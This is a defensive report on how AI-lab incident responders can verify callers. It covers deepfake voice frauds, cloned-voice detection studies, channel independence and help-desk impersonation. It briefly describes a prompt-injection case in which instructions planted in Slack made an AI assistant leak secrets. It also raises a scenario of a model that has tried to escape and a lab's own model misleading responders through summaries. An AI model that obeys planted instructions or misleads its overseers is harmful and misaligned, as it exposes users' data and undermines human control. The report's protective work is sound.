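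Of the five cases, only the attempt at Ferrari failed before any money moved. Unlike in the other cases, the target chose the check himself, by asking a personal question. The caller could prepare a voice, an accent and a story about China, but could not know which question was coming. The caller's odd intonation seems to have prompted the question, though the executive did not hang up because of the intonation alone. Personal questions also have weaknesses as a check.

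Fideuram and Arup both discovered the fraud through internal checks that did not pass through the fraudsters. The Arup employee asked head office, and Fideuram's internal controls picked up irregular transfers. Either check would have prevented the loss if it had come before the payment. This is a hopeful finding, because a lab can move a check ahead of the action it protects without buying anything.

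These cases are a skewed sample. Companies seldom announce a fraud that failed, and the Ferrari attempt is famous partly because the book question makes a good story. Some impostors have probably answered a personal question correctly, and many more have probably given up when an employee said she would call back. We therefore can't rank the methods of checking from five cases that reached the newspapers.

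Still, the advice that companies now get fits these cases. *Social engineering with deepfakes on the rise* (Gibson, 2026) summarises recommendations from the research firm Gartner, which wants companies to stop teaching staff to "spot the fake" and instead expect them to verify any consequential request, whichever channel it arrives on. That would have caught the Fideuram order, where nothing sounded fake. It also spares employees the awkwardness of accusing the chief executive of being an impostor. The Ferrari executive had to interrupt someone who might have been his boss, which some employees would not do.

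### How often does it happen?

Gartner surveyed 297 senior cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2026. According to Gibson, 41% knew of at least one social engineering incident in the past year that used a deepfake on an audio call with an employee, and 36% knew of at least one on a video call. Older methods remain more common, with 79% reporting phishing or a related fraud by email and 58% reporting phishing by voice or text message.

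The 41% covers only deepfake incidents on audio calls. Poireault (2026), in *CISOs Must Update Incident Response Playbooks for Multimodal Deepfakes*, reports it as "almost half" of security chiefs having had a deepfake incident of any sort, and Page also leaves out the restriction to audio calls. The published figures do not give the share of companies that had either an audio or a video incident. That share must be between 41%, if every company with a video incident also had an audio one, and 77%, if no company had both.

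The figures also don't show a rise, despite Gibson's headline. A year earlier, Gartner's *Why CIOs Can’t Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (2025) reported 43% for audio and 37% for video, from 302 respondents. With samples this small, each percentage could be off by five or six points through chance alone, so little probably changed between the two surveys. The number of attacks could still have grown, since a company with one incident and a company with 50 count equally. A higher figure from the 2025 survey, 62% (Gartner, 2025), is not comparable with the 41% because it also counts attacks that exploited automated processes, such as a voice check run by software.

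A larger difficulty is that security chiefs can only report what somebody noticed. The survey misses convincing fakes that nobody questioned and attempts that employees ignored without telling anyone. Some of the reported deepfakes may also have been ordinary human impersonators on a bad line. The figures don't show how many attempts succeeded. *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns* (Palmer, 2026) does report losses, from another survey. Three quarters of the cybersecurity leaders in that survey said that their organisation had faced a suspected deepfake incident in the past year, and a quarter of victims had lost more than $1 million, though some of the suspected incidents may not have involved deepfakes.

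The surveys suggest that fake calls to employees are common enough for a lab's security team to expect some. They do not give the chance that a particular call is fake, because Gartner's respondents were not reporting on calls during AI incidents, and the number of companies that received at least one fake call in a year doesn't account for the thousands of genuine calls those companies also received.

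### Where payment fraud is a poor guide

Fideuram got back more than half of its money, or at least found it in time to freeze it. Banks have a shared interest in recalling stolen funds and established ways to ask one another for help. If a thief copies a model's weights out of a lab, no equivalent of the Chinese bank can block the transfer and return the weights, because the thief may have made further copies within minutes. The engineer can disconnect the machines again as soon as he learns that the order was false, but he can't recall any data that left in the meantime. Detecting the fraud afterwards saved Fideuram tens of millions, but it would help him much less.

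A company that always pauses to verify large transfers loses very little, since few real acquisitions collapse because the money arrived an hour late. During an AI incident, the same pause suits requests to grant or restore access, such as handing over credentials or reconnecting machines, but not urgent orders to shut something down.

In all five cases, the impostor wanted the victim to do something. An attacker who is already inside a lab's systems may prefer that nobody does anything, and could call in a familiar voice to explain calmly that the alert was a false alarm. Payment fraud offers almost no evidence on how people respond to such a call. They might be less suspicious of it than of an order, because it brings welcome news and requires no effort.

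The attackers in an AI incident may also differ from these fraudsters. Whoever rang Ferrari could hang up and try another target, as the New York defendants allegedly did thousands of times. Someone who wants one particular lab's model has no other target and may call back the next night, better prepared. Il Giornale points out that the Fideuram fraudsters did not have to break into any computer system. An impostor in an AI incident may have done so, and may have been reading the staff's messages for weeks. If Vigna had recommended the book in a company chat, such a caller could have looked up the title.

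## Can people or software tell that a voice is fake?

The Ferrari executive grew suspicious partly because the caller's intonation sounded slightly mechanical. The engineer in the example call can't count on noticing the same thing, because listeners in recent experiments often took cloned voices for human ones and also doubted real voices. Software outperforms people on clean recordings but makes far more mistakes on phone and video calls. When fake calls are rare, most of its alarms are false.

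### How a clone is made

A few seconds of speech are enough to clone a voice, according to *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025), so one recorded conference talk by the head of security would be more than enough.

*The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) explains the voice-cloning method that now dominates research. A model first learns how people speak in general from many recordings. The impostor then gives it a text to read out and a short sample of the target's voice, and doesn't have to retrain it for each new target. In one common design, the model treats the sample as the beginning of a recording and continues it, predicting one small piece of sound at a time from the text and all the sound before it. Another component turns the pieces into audible speech.

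A voice clone made from a short sample tends to reproduce the physical qualities of a voice better than accent or habits of speech. A clone of the head of security might have her pitch but not her way of trailing off at the end of a sentence. Someone who works with her daily might notice the difference, but the engineer has heard her speak only twice.

Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text. The software extracts the words from the impostor's speech, discards most traces of the impostor's voice and regenerates the words in the target's voice. Many systems keep the timing of the original speech. When conversion runs live, the impostor can answer questions, interrupt and sound impatient. *PITCH* (2024) ranks live conversion as the most targeted of four kinds of phone scam, ahead of chatbots, replayed voices and robocalls.

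### "Is it synthetic?" and "is it her?"

The engineer's first two questions are separate tasks for a listener. Someone who is good at recognising voices can still be fooled, because a good clone sounds like its target.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested separate groups of listeners on two tasks, using clones of 220 people's voices. In the first, 304 listeners heard two clips and said whether the same person was speaking. They accepted a clone as the real speaker about 80% of the time. In the second, 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each voice was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

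A larger identity experiment found lower figures for both clones and real voices. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners said "same person" in 59% of responses when one of the two clips was a clone, and in only 69% when both were real recordings of one speaker, made on different occasions. An engineer who refused every caller whose voice seemed wrong would therefore refuse many genuine colleagues.

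These figures show that recognising a voice is now weak evidence that the caller is genuine. In the odds formula for confirmations, the ratio is the chance that a listener accepts the real person, 69%, divided by the chance that the listener accepts a clone, 59%, or about 1.2. If the engineer thought the caller was equally likely to be genuine or a clone, recognising her voice should raise his estimate that the call is genuine from 50% to only 54%. The voice is better evidence against an impostor without a clone. Tang and Groh's listeners mistook two different real speakers of the same sex, age group and accent group for the same person in 26% of responses, which gives a ratio of about 2.7 and would raise the engineer's estimate from 50% to 73%.

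In Barrington and colleagues' study, the typical listener accepted every genuine pair and 83% of the clones, so a genuine voice was again 1.2 times as likely to be accepted as a clone. These listeners found real voices much easier to match, probably because each speaker had recorded all the clips in similar conditions, but a match was no better evidence that the voice was real.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that listeners could barely tell cloned voices from real ones. In one experiment, 50 listeners called 58% of clones and 62% of real voices human. In another, the figures were 70% and 72%. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from both the cloned and real clips, so listeners had fewer clues than they would have on a phone call.

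But such clues may not help much. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people recordings of scam-call scripts, half read by actors and half by generic AI voices. Listeners relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, which the AI clips also contained. They got 37.5% right, often with moderate to high confidence. The experiment used two human speakers and two AI voices, so it is too small to show that people do worse than guessing.

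### Growing doubt about real voices

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), the largest study of whether people can tell synthetic speech from real, suggests that people have become more likely to reject real speech as fake. In an online game, 1,768 people judged clips from 138 speech systems. Accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% in a similar 2021 game to 64.1%, while accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%. Growing distrust may not explain the whole drop, because players were volunteers and the two games used different recordings. Accuracy on fakes also varied between systems, and players caught only 61% of clips from commercial services, which an impostor could easily use.

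Lavan and colleagues saw a similar effect within a single study. Listeners called the same real recordings human 81% of the time when the other clips were generic AI voices, but only 62% of the time when the other clips were convincing clones. A lab that tells its responders that someone is cloning voices should expect them to start doubting one another's real voices.

Training has helped only a little. Müller and Choong's players learned the right answer after every clip, and their accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after the fifteenth, then levelled off. Some of that gain may be due to better players continuing to play. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake speech without making their answers more accurate.

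Distraction may affect people's ability to detect a cloned voice less than one would expect. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) had 30 people do a light memory task while listening to real and cloned newsreaders. The task did not generally make them less accurate. However, the study did not test people under the pressure of an incident, such as being woken at two in the morning or having twenty minutes to save evidence.

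### Do colleagues do better?

Research on ordinary voices shows that people match familiar speakers more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so knowing a colleague's voice should help people spot a fake. The evidence on cloned voices is limited and mixed.

López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, asked 28 Spanish listeners to judge whether interviews with Spanish celebrities were real or cloned. The listeners were right 76.7% of the time when they knew the voice and 73.9% when they did not, a difference that chance could explain. Gohsen and colleagues review an experiment closer to a workplace setting, in which researchers cloned the voice of a university professor whom the participants knew. Participants recognised the clone as fake in 37% of cases.

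Still, people seem to notice some difference when a voice they know well is cloned. For *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, researchers recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. The 47 familiar listeners rated the clones as less trustworthy than the real recordings or about as trustworthy, while strangers tended to prefer the clones. Familiar listeners also gave higher ratings to clones that they thought sounded more like the speaker. However, the experiment measured impressions, and on a bad line it is easy to explain away a vague sense that a friend sounds off.

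*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), the one study that staged actual calls, describes scam calls within seven pairs of relatives or friends, with a cloned voice and the real person's number on the screen. The combination was highly persuasive, and context helped people explain away flaws in the voice. With 14 participants, the study is too small to give a success rate, but it closely resembles what happens to the engineer at 02:10.

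Knowing someone can also mislead a listener. CREST's *synthetic celebs fabricated family protecting against a new breed of cybercrime* describes an experiment in which one listener decided that a clip of Donald Trump must be genuine because the speaker was an "idiot". Similarly, an engineer might believe that a brusque caller is the head of security because the head of security is always brusque.

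### Detectors in the laboratory and on real calls

A detector is a program trained on labelled examples to score recordings, with a higher score meaning the voice is more likely to be synthetic. Its users choose the score at which it raises an alarm. Lowering this threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine speech. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine recordings flagged. At that threshold, a detector with a 5% equal error rate misses 5% of fakes and flags 5% of genuine recordings.

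Software detects fake voices better than people do when the recording is good. In Müller and Choong's game, the research team's detector was right 94.5% of the time, and the players 68.7%. The detector's accuracy fell to about 84% on fakes from speech models that generate sound piece by piece, as chatbots generate text. King considers unfamiliar generators a fundamental problem for detectors, and also that every detector flags some genuine speech as fake.

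Performance drops further outside the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online. One freely available audio detector scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on four measures in its original tests, but no more than 0.51 on any of them in this one. No commercial system reached 90% accuracy. Another freely available detector reached 86% after further training on part of the new material, so outdated training data accounted for much of the gap.

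Fake speech can be harder for software to detect on calls. Phone networks and meeting apps compress speech, and apps also suppress noise and echo, which can erase the faint traces that a detector needs. For *RTCFake* (2026), Xue, Yi and colleagues sent real and fake speech through seven services, including Zoom, WeChat and Telegram. A detector trained on clean recordings had an equal error rate of 5.4% on clean speech and an average of 13.8% on transmitted speech. The rate for individual services ranged from 6.8% to 20.4%. Training on transmitted speech as well, with a method designed for the purpose, reduced the average to 6.8%. Detectors trained on eight existing public datasets had average error rates of 34% or more on transmitted speech.

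Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, also found that compression can make detection less accurate. A simple detector's error rate rose from 9.5% to 23.5% when the compression did not match its training data. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, found that two AI-based compression methods, at low data rates, mainly made detectors worse at recognising genuine speech. A real colleague on a weak connection could therefore be flagged as fake.

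The most relevant test for a lab comes from Microsoft. Delgado and colleagues had 80 people role-play honest and fraudulent calls to a bank's call centre, using their own speech tools and phones. The researchers set their detectors to flag 1% of genuine speech as fake. At that setting, the system they judged best overall caught 88.2% of fakes that callers fed directly into the phone, but only 76.3% of those they played through a loudspeaker, which is a cruder method.

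Internal meetings may be easier for detectors. *Zero-Shot Temporal Localisation of Audio Deepfakes in Multi-Speaker Conversations* (2026) reports that two detectors wrongly flagged 1.7% and 0.4% of the seconds as fake in 40 one-minute excerpts from real meetings. At the higher rate, an hour-long incident call would still have about a minute of false alarms.

Buyers of detection software still have little independent evidence of how well it works on phone calls. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a vendor's paper, describes a public leaderboard with tests for nine kinds of phone compression, but the company running the leaderboard had not yet published results for those tests.

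### Asking the caller to hum

Another approach is to give the caller a task that cloning software handles badly. *DF-Captcha* (2022) suggests asking the caller to hum a tune, whisper, sing a few notes or clear their throat. Software then examines the second or so of sound. In *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023), a recorded voice might tell the caller to knock three times while introducing themselves. The system times and analyses the response. An impostor using live conversion has to produce a convincing result at once and can't pick the best of several takes.

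These tests go out of date. *DF-Captcha* chose its tasks because generative AI was known to struggle with them in 2022, and speech software has improved greatly since. A lab would have to keep trying its tests on current tools to know how reliable a pass is. Genuine callers could also fail, since the noise suppression in a meeting app may remove a knock or a hum. An impostor might switch off the voice-faking software to cough, because a cough reveals little about who is coughing.

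On video, the usual equivalent tests are asking the caller to turn sideways or pass a hand in front of the face. King expects fakes with both picture and sound to be easier to detect than sound alone, because the picture and sound may not match. But during an incident, a caller can plausibly blame a poor connection and leave the camera off. Passing these tests shows at most that the caller is live and not using software that fails them. Showing that the caller is the head of security would require a challenge that depends on something only she has, such as a secret key.

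### How many alarms are right?

Suppose a lab runs a detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine calls, roughly what Xue and colleagues' detector achieved on clean speech. The chance that a flagged call is fake depends on how common fakes are.

If 1 call in 1,000 is fake, a detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine calls will mostly raise false alarms. Out of 100,000 calls, it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes but also flag 4,995 of the 99,900 genuine calls. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, would be correct.

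Now suppose the lab is under attack and 1 call in 5 is fake. Of 1,000 calls, 200 are fake and the detector catches 190. It also flags 40 of the 800 genuine calls, so 190 of its 230 alarms are correct, or about 83%. Of the 770 calls that pass, 10 are fake, or about 1.3%.

The table repeats the calculation with measured error rates. It simplifies by applying each result to a whole call.

| Detector | Fakes caught | Genuine calls flagged | Alarms that are right, 1 in 1,000 fake | Alarms that are right, 1 in 5 fake | Passed calls that are fake, 1 in 5 fake |
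|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 95% | 5% | 2% | 83% | 1.3% |
| Delgado and colleagues, fake fed into the phone | 88.2% | 1% | 8% | 96% | 2.9% |
| Delgado and colleagues, fake played through a loudspeaker | 76.3% | 1% | 7% | 95% | 5.6% |
| Xue and colleagues, trained on clean speech, after transmission | 86.2% | 13.8% | 0.6% | 61% | 3.8% |

For routine use, the false alarm rate matters most. With the hypothetical detector, a lab with 2,000 calls a day would get about 100 false alarms for every two fakes, and staff would soon start ignoring the warning. Microsoft's stricter threshold cuts the false alarms to about 20 but lets more fakes through.

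During a known attack, an alarm deserves immediate attention, but genuine colleagues will also trigger some alarms. If 20 of them call in the first hour, the hypothetical detector has a 64% chance of flagging at least one, so the lab needs a quick way to clear a flagged caller.

A pass from the detector is harder to interpret. A 1.3% chance of a fake may be tolerable for a status update, but it's high for an order to reconnect a model that has tried to escape. The engineer should also start from the share of fakes among calls like this one, which may be well above 1 in 5 if an attacker wants this particular order carried out. The calculation also assumes that fakes get past the detector at random. An attacker who can obtain the same detector can test clones until one passes, and the detector may then miss that clone every time.

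### A prompt to verify

The best argument for a detector is that it can check every call, whereas people get tired and defer to rank. A warning on the screen also gives a junior engineer an excuse to question someone who may be their boss. If the only response to a warning is to call back on a number the lab already has, a false alarm wastes only a few minutes.

The argument against relying on detectors is that people will take the absence of a warning as a sign that the call is genuine. The Arup employee stopped doubting after one reassuring check, and a detector that finds nothing wrong could have the same effect. A detector can also help with only the first of the engineer's questions, whether the voice is synthetic. Even a perfect one would flag people who have lost their speech and use a clone of their own voice, and it would pass a real head of security whom an impostor had already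 deceived.

It is therefore sensible to let a detector's alarm prompt an extra check, but never to skip a check because a call passed. If a lab already verifies every consequential request, the detector will add little when a caller makes one. It could be more useful when the caller requests nothing, such as when a familiar voice gives a false all-clear.

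## Which communication channels can responders still trust?

A familiar voice proves little, and a detector can at best prompt another check, so the engineer in the example call depends heavily on the channel he uses to reach the head of security. Company chat is the easiest channel but one of the worst during an intrusion, because criminal groups have for years read their victims' chats and joined their response calls.

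### What the official guidance recommends

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gives the most specific advice. Its *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), written for civilian federal agencies, call for setting up chat rooms, phone bridges and a method of out-of-band coordination before an incident. They also advise agencies to run the security team's systems separately from the rest of their IT, and to phone the users of compromised machines instead of emailing them. CISA reasons that an aggressive attacker may try to mislead defenders, and may change methods after seeing that they have noticed the intrusion. CISA's *I've Been Hit By Ransomware* advises victims to coordinate by phone for the same reason.

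A security team that follows CISA's advice and phones users will sound like the criminals who ring employees, claim to be from IT and say that something is wrong with their computer. Obeying a fake call does little harm if the caller only wants the employee to unplug a laptop, but an employee who is asked for a password or remote access should hang up and ring the security team on a number printed on the staff badge.

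In the current NIST guide, Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to arrange in advance how they will coordinate with affected parties and to share information securely, but they do not recommend an out-of-band channel. They explain that the details of incident response change too often for a fixed document, and refer readers to CISA's playbooks for examples. The 2012 edition, NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, was more practical. It recommended several "separate and different" means of communication, including meetings in person and notices on paper, and a room where responders could gather.

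The 2012 guide also advised responders who got no answer to repeat the first attempt, wait perhaps 15 minutes, and then contact someone more senior. That is too slow for the example call. If the engineer first tries the head of security at 02:12, he won't try the next person until 02:27, three minutes before the process deletes the data. A lab would do better to let him try her deputy at the same time, and to tell him beforehand that the machines stay disconnected if neither answers.

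Emergency planners in the United States often use a scheme called PACE, which ranks channels as primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. NCSWIC's *Leveraging the PACE Plan into the Emergency Communications Ecosystem* (2023) presents it as a way to keep communicating when the usual channel fails. PNNL's *Interdependencies*, a flyer from a US national laboratory, gives examples, with email first, then mobile phones and texts, then satellite phones and radios, and finally runners with pen and paper.

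PACE ranks channels by how well they work, which is a poor guide to how hard they are to fake. A runner whom everyone knows is at the bottom of the list but is much harder to imitate than an email. An intruder who disables email and chat can also use the ranking to predict that people will turn to their phones next. According to IT Brew's *An action plan when a cyberattack takes down comms* (2023), Bryan Vorndran of the FBI's cyber division described a version of this in which attackers compromised chief executives' personal mobiles and flooded them with automated calls and texts, so the executives couldn't use them to organise the recovery.

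### Intruders on the response call

In March 2022, Microsoft reported in *DEV-0537 criminal actor targeting organizations for data exfiltration and destruction* that members of LAPSUS$, a criminal group it called DEV-0537, had joined victims' crisis calls and their discussions on Slack and Teams. The group had stolen data from several large technology companies, including Microsoft. Microsoft judged that joining these discussions showed the group what the victim knew and how it was responding, and gave the group somewhere to make its demands.

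Microsoft advised companies to have an out-of-band communication plan that responders could use for several days, and to limit access to the plan's documentation. It also told them to verify everyone on a response call by sight or sound. That check was reasonable in 2022, but cloned voices and faces have since made it much weaker.

Scattered Spider, a group known for attacking large companies and their contracted help desks, does much the same. *Scattered Spider* (2023), an FBI and CISA advisory updated in July 2025 with agencies from Canada, Australia and the UK, says the group searches a victim's Slack, Teams and email for talk of the intrusion. The intruders also "frequently join incident remediation and response calls", probably to learn how the security team is hunting them and to prepare another way in.

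Sometimes they do this by creating new staff identities, which they support with fake social media profiles. A responder who looked up an unfamiliar name in the staff directory and online would find it in both. The group has also used companies' internal communication tools to manipulate employees into giving more access. The FBI and CISA do not report how many victims this happened to, and their long list of countermeasures does not include a separate channel for responders.

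In the spring of 2025, hackers who had broken into the Co-op, a British retailer, sent their first extortion message to its head of cyber security in an internal Teams chat, the BBC reported. The Co-op told staff to keep their cameras on in meetings, to check that everyone present was genuine, and not to record or transcribe calls. Those rules would expose a stranger listening silently. They would be less effective against someone using a live deepfake, and they would not stop an intruder from reading chats through a colleague's account.

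### How an impostor gets a genuine account

An impostor can take over a colleague's account by persuading the help desk to reset its login. The FBI and CISA describe how Scattered Spider does this. Its members first call the help desk to learn what information it asks for before resetting a password. They collect those details about one employee from social media, leaked databases and further calls. Then they call again, posing as that employee, and ask the help desk to reset the password and move the second login step, such as a code or a prompt, to a device they control.

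After that, the impostor can use everything the employee reaches through the identity provider, the central service staff use to log in to the company's other systems. For most office workers this includes email, chat and video calls. In some earlier intrusions, Scattered Spider also added its own identity provider to the victim's login system. It could then sign in as any member of staff, even after the company had changed the passwords.

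The bleach manufacturer Clorox described such a reset in a lawsuit filed in California in July 2025. It alleges that an intruder called its service desk in August 2023 and said he had no password, and that an agent working for the contractor Cognizant gave him one. Clorox says agents also reset his second login step without the identity check its procedure required. It is claiming about $380 million in damages. Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for a narrow help-desk service, not cybersecurity, and that Clorox's own defences were inept.

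Marks and Spencer, another British retailer, has disclosed less. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee in July 2025 that the attackers got in that April through "sophisticated impersonation" involving a third party. He said they posed as someone and had that person's details, rather than just asking for a new password. Press reports describe a help-desk reset, which fits his account, but he did not specify the method. The company expected the attack to reduce its operating profit by about £300 million before insurance and savings.

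Advice on help desks became stricter after the attacks on British retailers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to review how help desks authenticate staff before resetting their passwords, especially staff with extensive access. Google's security researchers recommended verifying the identity of these employees on camera or in person, and calling back on a registered number before making high-risk changes.

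US standards give fairly little guidance on verifying callers. A draft of NIST's *SP 800-63A*, the guideline on proving people's identity before they enrol in an online service, does not cover verifying people who ring a support line or call centre. The FBI and CISA recommend login methods that resist phishing, such as hardware security keys, which are physical devices that hold a secret cryptographic key and prove they have it without revealing it. But a help desk removes most of that protection if it will register a new key for anyone with a plausible story.

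An AI incident would make the help desk's work harder. If the lab suspects stolen credentials, it may reset hundreds of accounts in one night, and an impostor's call would be one of many from tired, locked-out staff. Nelson and colleagues advise having a procedure for rebuilding the main authentication platform in an emergency. The procedure needs to cover how staff will prove who they are when they re-enrol, because the lab can't use the old platform to verify their identities.

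### A test of independence

A lab can't judge a channel by its name or by whether it uses encryption. What matters is whether an intruder who controls one channel would also control the other. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that an intruder controls the company chat, and the same chance for a second channel. If the two are independent, the chance that the intruder controls both is 1 in 100. If both depend on the same identity provider, and the intruder got in that way, it is still 1 in 10. (The figures are invented.)

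NIST has a security control for this subject, and *SC-37 Out-of-band Channels* lists physically separate network paths, local access without a network, and the post as examples. Separate cables are not enough, however. As WaterISAC's *Isolating OT Is Only Half the Plan* warned US water utilities in September 2026, a backup is also unreliable if it runs on a device that may already be compromised. The frauds and intrusions above suggest several more things that two channels can share. A responder can ask:

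1. Do people log in to this channel through the company's identity provider?
2. Can the company's usual administrators read it, add members or reset accounts?
3. Does it run on a device that an intruder may control?
4. Did the number or username come from a directory that an intruder could edit?
5. Could someone take over the account by taking over a telephone number?
6. Who chose this channel?

Question 4 matters even when the technology works. In March 2025, the US national security adviser, Mike Waltz, mistakenly added the editor of *The Atlantic* to a group on Signal, an encrypted messenger, where officials were discussing air strikes on Yemen. Encryption did not keep the messages from the editor, because he was a member of the group. *The Guardian* later reported that an internal review found Waltz's phone had saved the editor's number under a colleague's name.

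In a SIM swap (covered in Question 5), a criminal persuades a mobile operator to transfer someone's number to the criminal's own SIM card, and then receives that person's calls and texts. The FBI and CISA list SIM swaps among Scattered Spider's usual methods. Several encrypted messengers tie accounts to phone numbers, so a SIM swap can threaten those accounts too, unless their owners have set an additional PIN.

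The table applies the first five questions to common channels. Its entries are inferences from how companies usually set up these channels, so the answers may differ at a particular lab.

| Channel | Login and administrators | Device | Contact details | Telephone number | Main weakness left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company chat | Shared | Usually shared | From the company directory | Matters if login codes go to it | One stolen account gives an impostor a colleague's name |
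| Company video call | Shared | Usually shared | From the company calendar | Matters for people who dial in | Silent listeners; cloned voices and faces |
| Call to a personal mobile | Separate | Separate, unless the phone also holds work accounts | Separate if the number comes from an older printed list | Essential | SIM swaps, flooding with calls, cloned voices |
| Encrypted messenger on a separate device | Separate if the accounts do not use the company login | Separate | Separate if members added one another in person | Often needed to register | A wrong or outdated member in the group |
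| Meeting in person | None | None | None, if people know one another by sight | None | Slow; little help with strangers or insiders |

Question 6 has no column because the answer depends on the occasion. At Arup, the fraudsters had chosen the video meeting that reassured the employee, and any channel in the table would fail in the same way if an impostor proposed it. For example, an impostor could announce in the company chat that responders are moving to a new secure group, and include a link to join. A lab can prevent this by setting up the group beforehand. A real announcement then only has to tell people to switch, and anyone who receives a link knows that something is wrong.

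In the example call, the engineer should hang up and dial the head of security's mobile from a printed list. A caller can forge the number that appears on his screen, but that does not divert his outgoing call. If a criminal had swapped her SIM, the call would reach the criminal instead, so calling a second person on the list, at another number, is a better check than talking longer to whoever answers the first call. Colleagues can add a code or a key to any of these channels as evidence of who is on the line.

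WaterISAC recommends choosing the few spare devices that response leaders will use and bringing them under management so that they stay updated and secure. But if the company's usual administrators manage them with their usual accounts, the devices fail question 2, because an intruder with an administrator's account could lock or wipe them along with everything else. A separate management account, held by two or three people who do not log in to it through the company's identity provider, would avoid this but be somewhat less convenient.

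### AI tools inside the company's channels

At an AI lab, some members of a channel may be programs. A meeting transcriber joins a video call through someone's calendar, then saves a transcript in the company's document store. An intruder who can read that store could get a full record of the call even if responders had removed every stranger from it. Scattered Spider has had to search past conversations itself, but an intruder at a lab could use an assistant that answers questions about them. Depending on how the lab has set it up, an agent with permission to post can also send messages under an employee's name.

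Labs have another problem, because the model under investigation may be the one that powers these tools. If a lab uses that model to summarise the incident channel for people who join late, they will depend on it for their understanding of the incident. Even a summary that isn't deceptive could do damage by leaving out why the machines are offline, a fact that might have made the engineer question the order. No public report describes a model misleading responders in this way, but OpenAI has already told an internal model to post its results to Slack, so some models do have access to staff messaging tools.

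An outsider can also steer an assistant without controlling it. In August 2024, the security firm PromptArmor showed that instructions planted in a public Slack channel could make Slack's AI assistant display a malicious link when it answered another user's question. If the user clicked the link, it would send a secret from their private channel to the attacker. Slack fixed the flaw, but any assistant that reads messages from people the lab does not trust has the same general weakness, because a language model can mistake text it reads for instructions.

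Intruders have already used one company's internal AI tool against it. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Binance's own investigation, which Futurism covered in November, the hackers prepared for months, including by holding sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

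The AI may have mattered less than this suggests. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the only new element was the AI tool, which belonged to Binance rather than the attacker, and that the other steps needed no AI. That makes the theft relevant to a lab, which is likely to have more internal AI tools than most companies. A single case can't show how often intruders look for such tools, and it is an inference that they would use one to pose as a colleague during the response.

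A lab can prepare by listing every program that can read or post in its channels and, for each one, someone who can remove it at night. During an incident, the responders' channel should have no programs in it. Responders can still use AI outside that channel. Hugging Face's team, for example, analysed its logs with a model on its own machines. A model can do this without seeing the responders' plans.

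### What spare channels cost

Backup channels become unreliable because nobody needs them day to day. Staff leave, numbers change, and people forget the PINs for apps they rarely open. *Communicating Under Pressure* (2026), guidance from CISA and its partner agencies for service providers on handling outages, advises keeping contact lists up to date and regularly testing backup methods for use when the main systems are "degraded or compromised". In its lessons from an intrusion at a federal agency, CISA (2025) also listed maintaining and practising the response plan among the key actions.

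Practitioners mostly keep backup channels from decaying by making people use them. Denis Calderone, a consultant quoted by Security Magazine, takes away clients' email and Teams early in a rehearsal. He considers most of the 2026 guidance old advice, but values its explicit assumption that a company's main channels may be unreliable in a crisis. BlackBerry's *Out-of-Band Communications* adds that a backup has to work under poor conditions, not only in a tidy exercise. BlackBerry sells such systems, so its argument for buying one deserves some caution, but a lab can also test its existing phones and printed lists under poor conditions.

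A spare channel also leaves people out. The outside lawyer, the night-shift contractor and the cloud provider's engineer may not have the device or the app, and some will have information the responders need. Anyone left out is easier to deceive, because they expect an invitation and can't ask the group whether it is real. The usual remedy is a small core group with named alternates, one of whom is assigned to phone outsiders on numbers taken from their contracts.

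Microsoft advises keeping the plan closely held, which makes this harder. An intruder could read a plan stored on the lab's internal website and learn which channel the responders will move to. But if only four people have a copy, the on-call engineer may not know whom to call at 02:10. The lab could mostly meet both needs by giving every responder a printed card with the phone numbers and the rule for switching channels, and restricting the fuller plan to the core group.

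Lawyers raise concerns about record-keeping. Messages on a private phone may never reach the company's archive, and some encrypted messengers delete them after a set time. In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice told companies under investigation that their duty to preserve documents covers disappearing messages. So a lab that expects a regulator's questions or a lawsuit after an incident can't let its responders use whatever app they like on default settings.

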